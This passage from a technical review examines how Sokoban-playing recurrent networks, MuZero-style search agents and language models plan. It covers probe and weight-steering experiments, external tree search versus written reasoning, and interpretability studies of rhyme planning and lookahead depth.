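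Bush and colleagues also tested the network on levels with no agent. Every training level has an agent, and boxes cannot be pushed without one, but the probes still detected routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels the network later lost the plan, for reasons the researchers do not know. The result suggests that the network can plan the boxes' routes without first planning the agent's path.

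All of these levels are handmade, and the researchers chose them to make the plans easy to see. They show that the network can replan, but not how often it succeeds.

### More boxes

Adding boxes to a board of the same size makes ordinary search need much more computation. On an empty 8 by 8 floor, going from four boxes to seven raises the number of possible arrangements of the boxes and the player from about 38 million to about 35 billion.

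Guez and colleagues trained DRC networks on levels with four boxes and tested them with up to seven:

| Agent | Drop in performance with seven boxes |
|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 3.5% |
| DRC(1,1) | 18.5% |
| I2A | 34% |

The figure for I2A, which has a learned world model, comes from the 2017 paper that introduced it, *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Guez and colleagues did not repeat the test, and I2A was a weaker player to begin with, so the table does not show that a world model makes an agent worse at handling extra boxes. The two DRC networks had the same training, so they are easier to compare, and the gap between them shows how much network design matters.

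Because the DRC applies the same weights at every square, a fifth box starts a route in the same way as the first four, which helps to explain the small loss. Probes on levels with five and six boxes support this, and Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network links all the boxes to targets within the first six steps. Each extra box adds only one route but multiplies the number of whole-board arrangements, so planning by route saves work. However, the routes are more likely to interfere with each other as the floor fills up.

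### Larger boards

The DRC cannot play on a larger board as it stands. Its recurrent layers would accept one, but the network that turns their output into an action expects exactly 10 by 10 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced this output stage. They trained a probe to predict the agent's next move from each square separately, and combined the squares' predictions into one score for each direction:

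score = 1.21 × average − 0.06 × maximum + 0.21 × share of positive squares + bias

The average, the maximum and the share can all be computed for any number of squares. The new output stage has 135 parameters instead of about 800,000, and the researchers fitted it on ordinary 10 by 10 levels. They did not retrain the recurrent layers, which build the plan.

They tested this network on a public collection of puzzles that people had made for human players, allowing up to 1,000 steps per level:

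| Size of level | Levels | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 by 10 | 486 | 221 | 45% |
| One dimension above 10 | 203 | 38 | 19% |
| Both dimensions above 10 | 484 | 64 | 13% |

The 64 large levels are good evidence that what the layers learned about building routes does not depend on particular positions on a 10 by 10 board. The low percentages are harder to interpret. Size cannot be the only problem, because the network failed more than half of the levels that were no larger than its training boards. Puzzle makers design levels to be difficult, while a random generator produces the Boxoban levels, and larger puzzles tend to have more boxes as well as more squares.

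The replacement output stage must also cause some of the failures. On medium Boxoban levels, it chose the same action as the original only 77.9% of the time. Many of the differences will be harmless, since two moves are often equally good, but a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Results for individual collections show how much the kind of puzzle matters:

| Collection | Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Best result with thinking steps | Largest level solved |
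|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 10 by 12 |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 18 by 21 |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% | 14 by 10 |
| XSokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 13 by 19 |
| Sokoban | 50 | 0% | 0% | None |

Dimitri & Yorick is a children's set of levels with at most five boxes each. In Sokoban Jr. 1, the network solved 14 of the 19 levels larger than its training boards, including one with almost four times their area. The researchers also had trouble with the collections in which the network solved no levels.

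Thinking steps made little difference on most collections. Two to four steps sometimes helped, and one XSokoban level needed 128. The network solved another level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. A tree search that uses exact rules can keep a complete solution while it looks for a better one. The DRC has no separate store for a finished plan, and further passes can damage the plan it has.

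### Why long routes fade

The mixed puzzle collections cannot separate distance from other kinds of difficulty, so Taufeeque and colleagues built levels that are long but simple. In these zig-zag levels, the agent must push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The pattern can be made any size by adding and lengthening lanes. The network solved every size up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 up. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the route, and no number of thinking steps helped.

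If the agent only lacked time, extra thinking steps would help. They did when Bush and colleagues varied the length of their corridor trap. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps. With corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three thinking steps to do so. The extra steps gave information time to travel the longer distance, whereas in the large zig-zag levels it never arrived.

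In their later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues found the reason by looking at how the plan develops on larger versions of the level in which a route has to back out of a dead end. The network solved the level at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. On the 40 by 40 board, the activation that marks a route weakened with every square and died out after 10 to 15. Training had made the plan-extension kernels just strong enough for boards on which boxes and targets are never far apart.

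An invented example shows why running the network for more ticks cannot fix this. Suppose a route starts with an activation of 1, each square passes on 80% of its activation to the next, and the network loses the route once the activation falls below 0.1. The activation is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 after 10 squares and 0.086 after 11, so the route ends at the tenth square however many ticks the network runs. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, and the route reaches 56 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation grows until something else limits it.

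The researchers tested this on the real network by multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state, leaving everything else unchanged. They call this method weight steering. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level at 40 by 40, but routes still faded on much larger boards. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 solution as 1.4. The more detailed account in the appendix gives it as 1.2, and there a factor of 1.4 leaves the network stuck in a loop on that board.

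A factor of 1.4 made the kernels too strong. The plan settled on a wrong path that the network could not undo, while activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step. Routes must be strong enough to cross the board but weak enough for negative activation to erase them. Multiplying all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

Weight steering shows fairly clearly why the network failed on these levels. The network already had a rule for extending a route, and the rule remained correct on a board with 16 times the area of its training boards. But the signal was too weak on the larger board, because nothing in training had required a stronger one. Changing existing weights by 20% fixed this without new examples, which would be very surprising if the network had only memorised patterns from small boards.

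The repair is limited evidence for learned planning. Researchers who understood the mechanism, rather than the network itself, worked out which weights to change and by how much, and they tested the result on two simple patterns. They do not report whether steering helps with the hundreds of large puzzles that the network failed, many of which require a careful order of pushes as well as a long route.

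A search program with exact rules has no signal that fades, so it predicts the hundredth push as accurately as the first. It is limited by the number of positions it has to examine. A 40 by 40 board with a wall around the edge and a single box has at most 1,444 × 1,443 arrangements of box and player, or about 2.1 million, and a computer can check all of them. With many boxes, there are far too many arrangements to check, while the DRC would only have to draw more routes.

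### Unfamiliar mazes

A network that can solve larger mazes than it trained on may still fail on mazes of another kind. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, studied networks that repeat the same layers to solve a maze, so they can train on small mazes and then run for longer on large ones. Some generalised to larger mazes but did badly when the mazes differed from the training set in other ways, for example by containing loops. Taufeeque and colleagues summarise the study as arguing that these networks do not implement correct algorithms.

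The maze network from the earlier FAR AI project fills in dead ends, working inwards from the ends of passages. This leaves a single path in a maze of any size, provided the maze has no loops. A loop has no end where the filling can start, so it stays open and the remaining squares no longer form a single path. Such a network would pass tests on loop-free mazes of any size but fail on mazes with loops.

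The Sokoban results do not rule out a similar weakness. The zig-zag and dead-end levels get longer without introducing new kinds of interaction between boxes, so success on them shows that the rule for extending routes works over longer distances. It provides little evidence of whether the network can solve puzzles that depend on something the rule leaves out.

An agent with a search program can try moves in a new maze before it commits to one, which might make it more reliable there. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with MuZero in Minipacman. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them in new ones, drawn from either the same generator or a different one. The agents did not learn during the test, but the researchers could vary how long the agents searched and replace the learned model with the true simulator.

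Search with the learned model raised the score very slightly, up to 125 simulations per move. With more simulations the score fell sharply, which Hamrick and colleagues attribute to the model's errors building up as it predicts further ahead. The ghosts in this game also move partly at random, while MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each action, so some error would remain even in a familiar maze.

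The true simulator gave larger gains, especially to agents that had trained on few mazes, so accurate predictions can make up for some lack of experience. But the scores levelled off far below what an agent reaches by training directly on the new mazes, and at 3,125 simulations they began to fall here too. The simulator makes no errors about walls or food, so this decline must come from the network's policy and values. These had adapted to the training mazes, and a larger search relied on them in more situations where they were inaccurate.

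Hamrick and colleagues argue from this that search cannot help the agent if its policy and values do not carry over to a new setting, but that if they do carry over, it is unclear why the agent needs a model. They suggest that a network design that reflects how the world works may matter as much for generalisation as a better model does, and they cite the DRC as an example.

In practice the dilemma is less severe, because a network can generalize partly to new situations. In the forgotten chess puzzles, the network's value estimates were usually right where its policy was wrong, so a search could correct the choice of move. Search helps most when the value estimates are better than the policy's first choice. In the unfamiliar mazes, both seem to have been poor. The maze result also comes from one small game, with agents trained on at most 100 mazes. The DRC trained on 900,000 Sokoban levels,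 so the two sets of results do not show which kind of agent would cope better after equally varied training.

### Worlds that the agent sees only in part

In Sokoban the agent receives the whole board at every step, so a new wall on the far side is visible immediately. The detour from S is harder for an agent that sees only its surroundings, because it can choose B only if it has already found the passage beyond A closed and remembers this.

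In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2025) built such a world, called ForageWorld. It is a large environment in which an agent looks for patches of food that run out, avoids predators, and never sees the whole area at once. The agents were recurrent networks that learned from reward alone. The researchers analysed them much as biologists study animals, comparing their movements with the activity inside their networks. They found structured behaviour that resembled planning, although the agents had no world model and no memory beyond their recurrent state.

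This extends the evidence beyond small, fully visible boards, but it bears less directly on finding new routes than the moving walls in Sokoban do. An agent that returns to a distant patch of food may have worked out a route or may be going back the way it came out of habit, and these look the same until something blocks the usual way. A detour test would put a barrier across the familiar path, let the agent see it, and record whether the agent's next choice takes it into account. If the agent changed its route only after bumping into the barrier several times, that would suggest it was relying on stored habits.

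### Changed rules

In all the Sokoban tests, a push still moved a box one square, even when walls appeared, there were more boxes or the board was larger. The DRC's plan-extension kernels encode this rule in their weights.

If boxes started to slide until they hit something, the board would look the same, so the network would plan as before. It would mark a route that stops at a target in the middle of an open floor, and the first push would send the box past the target and against the far wall. The network would then replan from the new board with the same wrong rule, but a box against the outer wall can never leave it. In the detour from S, this corresponds to a passage that has closed while the map still shows it as open.

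MuZero would do no better at first, because its learned model would keep predicting pushes of one square until the agent had collected new experience and retrained on it. A DRC might in principle use its recurrent state to detect that pushes have unexpected results and adjust within a level, but training on ordinary Sokoban does not reward that ability.

AlphaZero has an advantage in this case because a programmer can replace the function that computes the next position, and the search then predicts every sliding box correctly. But the programmer has to know the new rule, and the network that guides the search still has priors and values from the old game. Those may be a poor guide, since even shuffled starting positions considerably weakened the smallest chess network of Ruoss and colleagues.

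Levin Tree Search examines at most a solution's length divided by its probability under the policy, measured in positions, before finding that solution. Without a trained network's guidance, if the policy treats all four moves alike, this limit is 10 × 4¹⁰, or about 10 million positions, for a solution of 10 moves, and about 22 trillion for a solution of 20. A program that knows the new rules could therefore find short solutions without further training, but for long ones it would need a network that had learned the new game.

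## Language models: written reasoning, hidden planning and external search

A programmer can give a search program new rules for a board game, but most questions people ask a language model have no programmable rules, list of legal moves or clear test of whether the task is finished. Planning can still take place in the model's written reasoning, in its hidden computation or in an external search.

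A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs its layers once, in a forward pass, to choose each token. It may work something out within a single pass, as Leela's network does. It may also write out its reasoning before it answers, and this text can carry intermediate results forward because each token becomes input to later passes. An outside program can also have the model generate several possible next steps, then score them and select which to continue. Only this last method is decision-time search. When a model compares alternatives in its written reasoning, the network itself determines what to try and when to stop.

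*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, likens written reasoning to a recurrent network whose hidden state is text. In a counting task, for example, an attention head attends to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5". Written text remains, so a model can return to a line of reasoning it abandoned earlier, whereas in the DRC the marks for a rejected route fade.

### When reward alone favours thinking

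Reasoning text earns no reward itself and delays the answer that does. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) worked out when model-free training would still favour it. Their model has an environment state s and a thought state τ. Ordinary actions change s and may earn a reward, while thought actions change only τ and earn none. The policy depends on both states, so a thought can change what the agent does next.

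An optimal agent never thinks. If it takes k thought actions before it acts in thought state τ*, its value is

v(s, τ) = γᵏ · v(s, τ*)

and it would do better to take the same action immediately. Thinking pays only while the policy is still imperfect. A round of policy improvement changes one choice at a time and assumes that the old policy will make all the later ones. It selects a thought leading to τ′ only if, for every ordinary action a,

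γ · v(s, τ′) > r(s, a) + γ · v(s′, τ)

where s′ is the state that a leads to. This can hold only if the agent already does better from τ′ than from τ.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten squares and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent always walks left in one thought state and right in the other. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent is three squares away in the walk-left state. Stepping right once and then walking left again gives no reward. Switching thought states and then walking right gives a discounted reward of 0.9³ = 0.729, so in the first round of improvement the agent learns to think. Later rounds correct the walk-left state, starting with the squares near the goal. After ten rounds the agent walks straight to the goal without thinking, for a discounted reward of 0.9² = 0.81.

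Language models meet the condition because they already answer better after some texts than after others. Hanna and Corrado asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers. No model got more than 7.2% right when given only the numbers, but accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1% when the prompt included partial sums. The researchers supplied those partial sums and left only one addition to do, so the test shows that a good thought state is valuable, but not that the models would have reached it unaided.

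They also built an example without language. An agent on a 5 by 5 grid first learned, by imitation, to walk to one corner after outputting "A" and to the opposite corner after outputting "B". They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order, and it learned to output "A", walk, output "B" and walk again. Agents without the earlier training never learned the task. A pretrained agent that could not output letters did learn the task, because a few steps downwards also triggered its habit of walking to the lower corner, but it learned much more slowly.

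### Where the comparison with pacing fails

That last agent used movement as a kind of thought, similar to the DRC's pacing. But in most of the DRC's loops, standing still worked just as well as walking. Hanna and Corrado distinguish the DRC, where thinking is computation inside the policy, from their own model, where thinking is an action that the policy selects. In written reasoning, the choice of words matters because the words are the thought state, so a wrong partial sum is likely to produce a wrong answer.

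The theory also assumes that no reward is negative, since an agent that expects penalties might think just to postpone them. Sokoban deducts points for every step, so the proofs do not cover it. A language model also begins reinforcement learning with abilities that the right text can elicit, while the DRC began with random weights and had to learn the calculation that it continues when given extra time.

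### Rewarding answers, and a failed tree search

The best-known case of thinking learned from reward is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its training used only rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its reasoning grew longer during training, even though the rewards did not depend on length. This fits Hanna and Corrado's account, but longer reasoning does not necessarily contain a search.

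DeepSeek's researchers also tried to copy AlphaZero, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. They prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then used MCTS with a pre-trained value model to find answers to train on. This did not work well, they report, because the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than that of chess moves, and because the value model guides every step, so its quality limits the quality of the text. MCTS could still improve answers at decision time, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model.

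Tree search did help in *DeepSearch* (2025), which used it during the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record for its size at the time, and training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, which gives the search a dependable signal.

A model can also earn more reward without learning to search. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models to pick the best move in tic-tac-toe. Accuracy reached 27% to 76%, compared with at most 8% for untrained models answering in the same format. Inside the best model, training mainly strengthened information obvious from the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed. The model still only weakly represented forks, in which a player threatens to win in two ways. On boards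 that were rotations or reflections of each other, it chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about much larger ones.

Training a model on the written steps of a search does not always work either. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained a small model to write out the steps of perfect puzzle solvers. The model learned most kinds of puzzle, but its accuracy on cryptarithms, in which letters stand for digits, stayed near 5% through eleven versions of the text and further training by reward. The paper's explanation is that the model could imitate a calculation that runs straight forward, but could not keep track of what it had already tried or decide when to stop.

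### Search outside and inside a game-playing model

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of search with one model. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on games written as text. It reads a position and writes legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It also writes the position that follows a move, so in chess it could serve as its own world model. On randomly generated boards unlike any in normal play, it got the next position right 99.6% of the time.

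For external search, an MCTS program called this model at every new position. These are the ratings at each budget:

| Simulations per move | Chess | Fischer random chess | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 1,561 | 499 | not tested |
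| 2,000 | 3,209 | 1,602 | not tested | not tested |

The columns use different scales. The chess ratings are based on Stockfish's ratings in fast games, although the language model's search is too slow to play at that speed. In the other columns, 0 is the rating of a basic MCTS with no trained network. The first row for Connect Four and Hex also uses a cruder way of reading the model's values. This method lowered the model's chess rating by 48 points, so search does not account for the whole gain in Connect Four and Hex. In Hex, a game engine supplied the rules.

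For internal search, Schultz and colleagues wrote out search trees as text, used Stockfish to evaluate the positions, and trained the model to produce such trees. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. Without an outside program, the model then writes the candidate moves, the positions they lead to and their values, and ends with its choice. In one position, its first evaluation favoured the wrong move, but it found the only winning move after following three lines a step further.

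Playing strength rose with the length of the text, up to trees four moves wide and two deep. The model built a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of positions. A language model can therefore learn to search in writing, at least in a game where an engine can supply vast numbers of worked examples. But the researchers designed the search procedure and set its size, rather than leaving the model to discover the procedure from reward.

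### Planning a rhyme

A model may also plan text in its activations before writing it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for a concept. The model ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, both the ending and the words leading up to it changed. When they injected features for a chosen word as the model completed 25 other poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

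In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the text leading up to it (backward planning). For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

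This plan covers a word or two. In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models to a new rhyme, but the words the models wrote before it did not make it more likely. The steered models reached the new rhyme as often when continuing the original line as when continuing the line they had written under steering. Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the largest model.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three model families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each. The researchers then replaced the activations there, or at the last word of the first line, with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme:

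| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information that the probes had found at the line break. The other models kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with, which does not require an ending selected in advance. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. The test used only five pairs of couplets and measured only the final rhyme, so it does not establish backward planning even in that model.

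*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models. Ma and Rui cite it as finding that most models keep the rhyme information at the last word, so their paper differs from it mainly on whether using that information counts as a plan.

### How far one pass can look ahead

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps a model can work through before it writes, which rhymes do not show. The test uses a graph in which several equally long branches leave one starting point. The model receives the list of links and the end point of one branch, and must immediately name the first point on that branch. The links near the start do not indicate which branch is correct, so the model has to trace the links back from the end.

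Each model trained on branches of a single length and received feedback only on whether its final answer was right. A tiny transformer managed three steps, and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o managed five. GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off and worked examples in the prompt, managed seven. A model passed if it beat guessing for at least one number of branches, so these limits are generous. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so seven is not a current maximum.

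The models struggle mostly with discovering the method. Those trained on five steps could handle up to eight, but those trained directly on six or more learned nothing. Earlier work that mixed short and long problems in training got small transformers to at least 15 steps. This may help explain why the DRC learned to plan from reward. Its levels contained routes of many lengths and it earned a point for each box, whereas these models got no useful signal until the whole calculation was right.

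The difficulty disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the route backwards. The model solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

A model might still work out its answer internally and write its reasoning afterwards. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used probes to test for this on 12 kinds of task. When a model had to decide whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times, the probes did no better than guessing until it had counted the last digit, and then exceeded 90% accuracy. So on step-by-step problems, the model reaches its answer through the written steps. On easier questions, the probes found a rough signal of the answer early on.

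### Search and reasoning at equal cost

External search can greatly help a model that reasons poorly by itself. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 result on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it wrote one chain of reasoning, and 74% with Tree of Thoughts, a program that branches into several partial solutions and keeps the most promising. But Tree of Thoughts also used more computation, because it generated and judged many more steps.

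Counting tokens does not fully correct for this. Suppose one method writes a single chain of 3,000 tokens, and another writes 30 branches of 100 tokens each. If a scoring model of the same size reads 1,000 tokens to judge each branch, the second method processes 30,000 more tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the compute used for scoring separately from that used for writing, along with the time taken. Many published studies do not, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) concludes that their results cannot currently be compared fairly.

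More search does not reliably help either. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) finds that AlphaZero-style search over a model's outputs can fail to improve as its budget grows, and proposes a different way of dividing the budget among candidates. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila and Maurya, 2026) tests a method that merges similar branches to save work. The method found candidate answers quickly but discarded so many paths that it had none left to explore, and additional tokens then did not help. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) finds that the best shape of search depends on the model. A model whose answers vary widely needs a strong outside signal before deep search helps.

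A model can also be trained to reproduce the gains from search. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to prefer the branches a tree search kept over those it dropped. The model then matches the quality of the search while writing a single chain of reasoning, much as an amortised policy learns from the results of MCTS.

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to an equal comparison by testing tree search against repeated sampling and step-by-step revision with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens. But the budget excludes computation by the model that scores each step, and the researchers switched off Qwen3-32B's trained reasoning because it used too many tokens. None of these studies compares a model's trained reasoning with external search over the same model at equal total computation,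 so they do not show which uses computation better.
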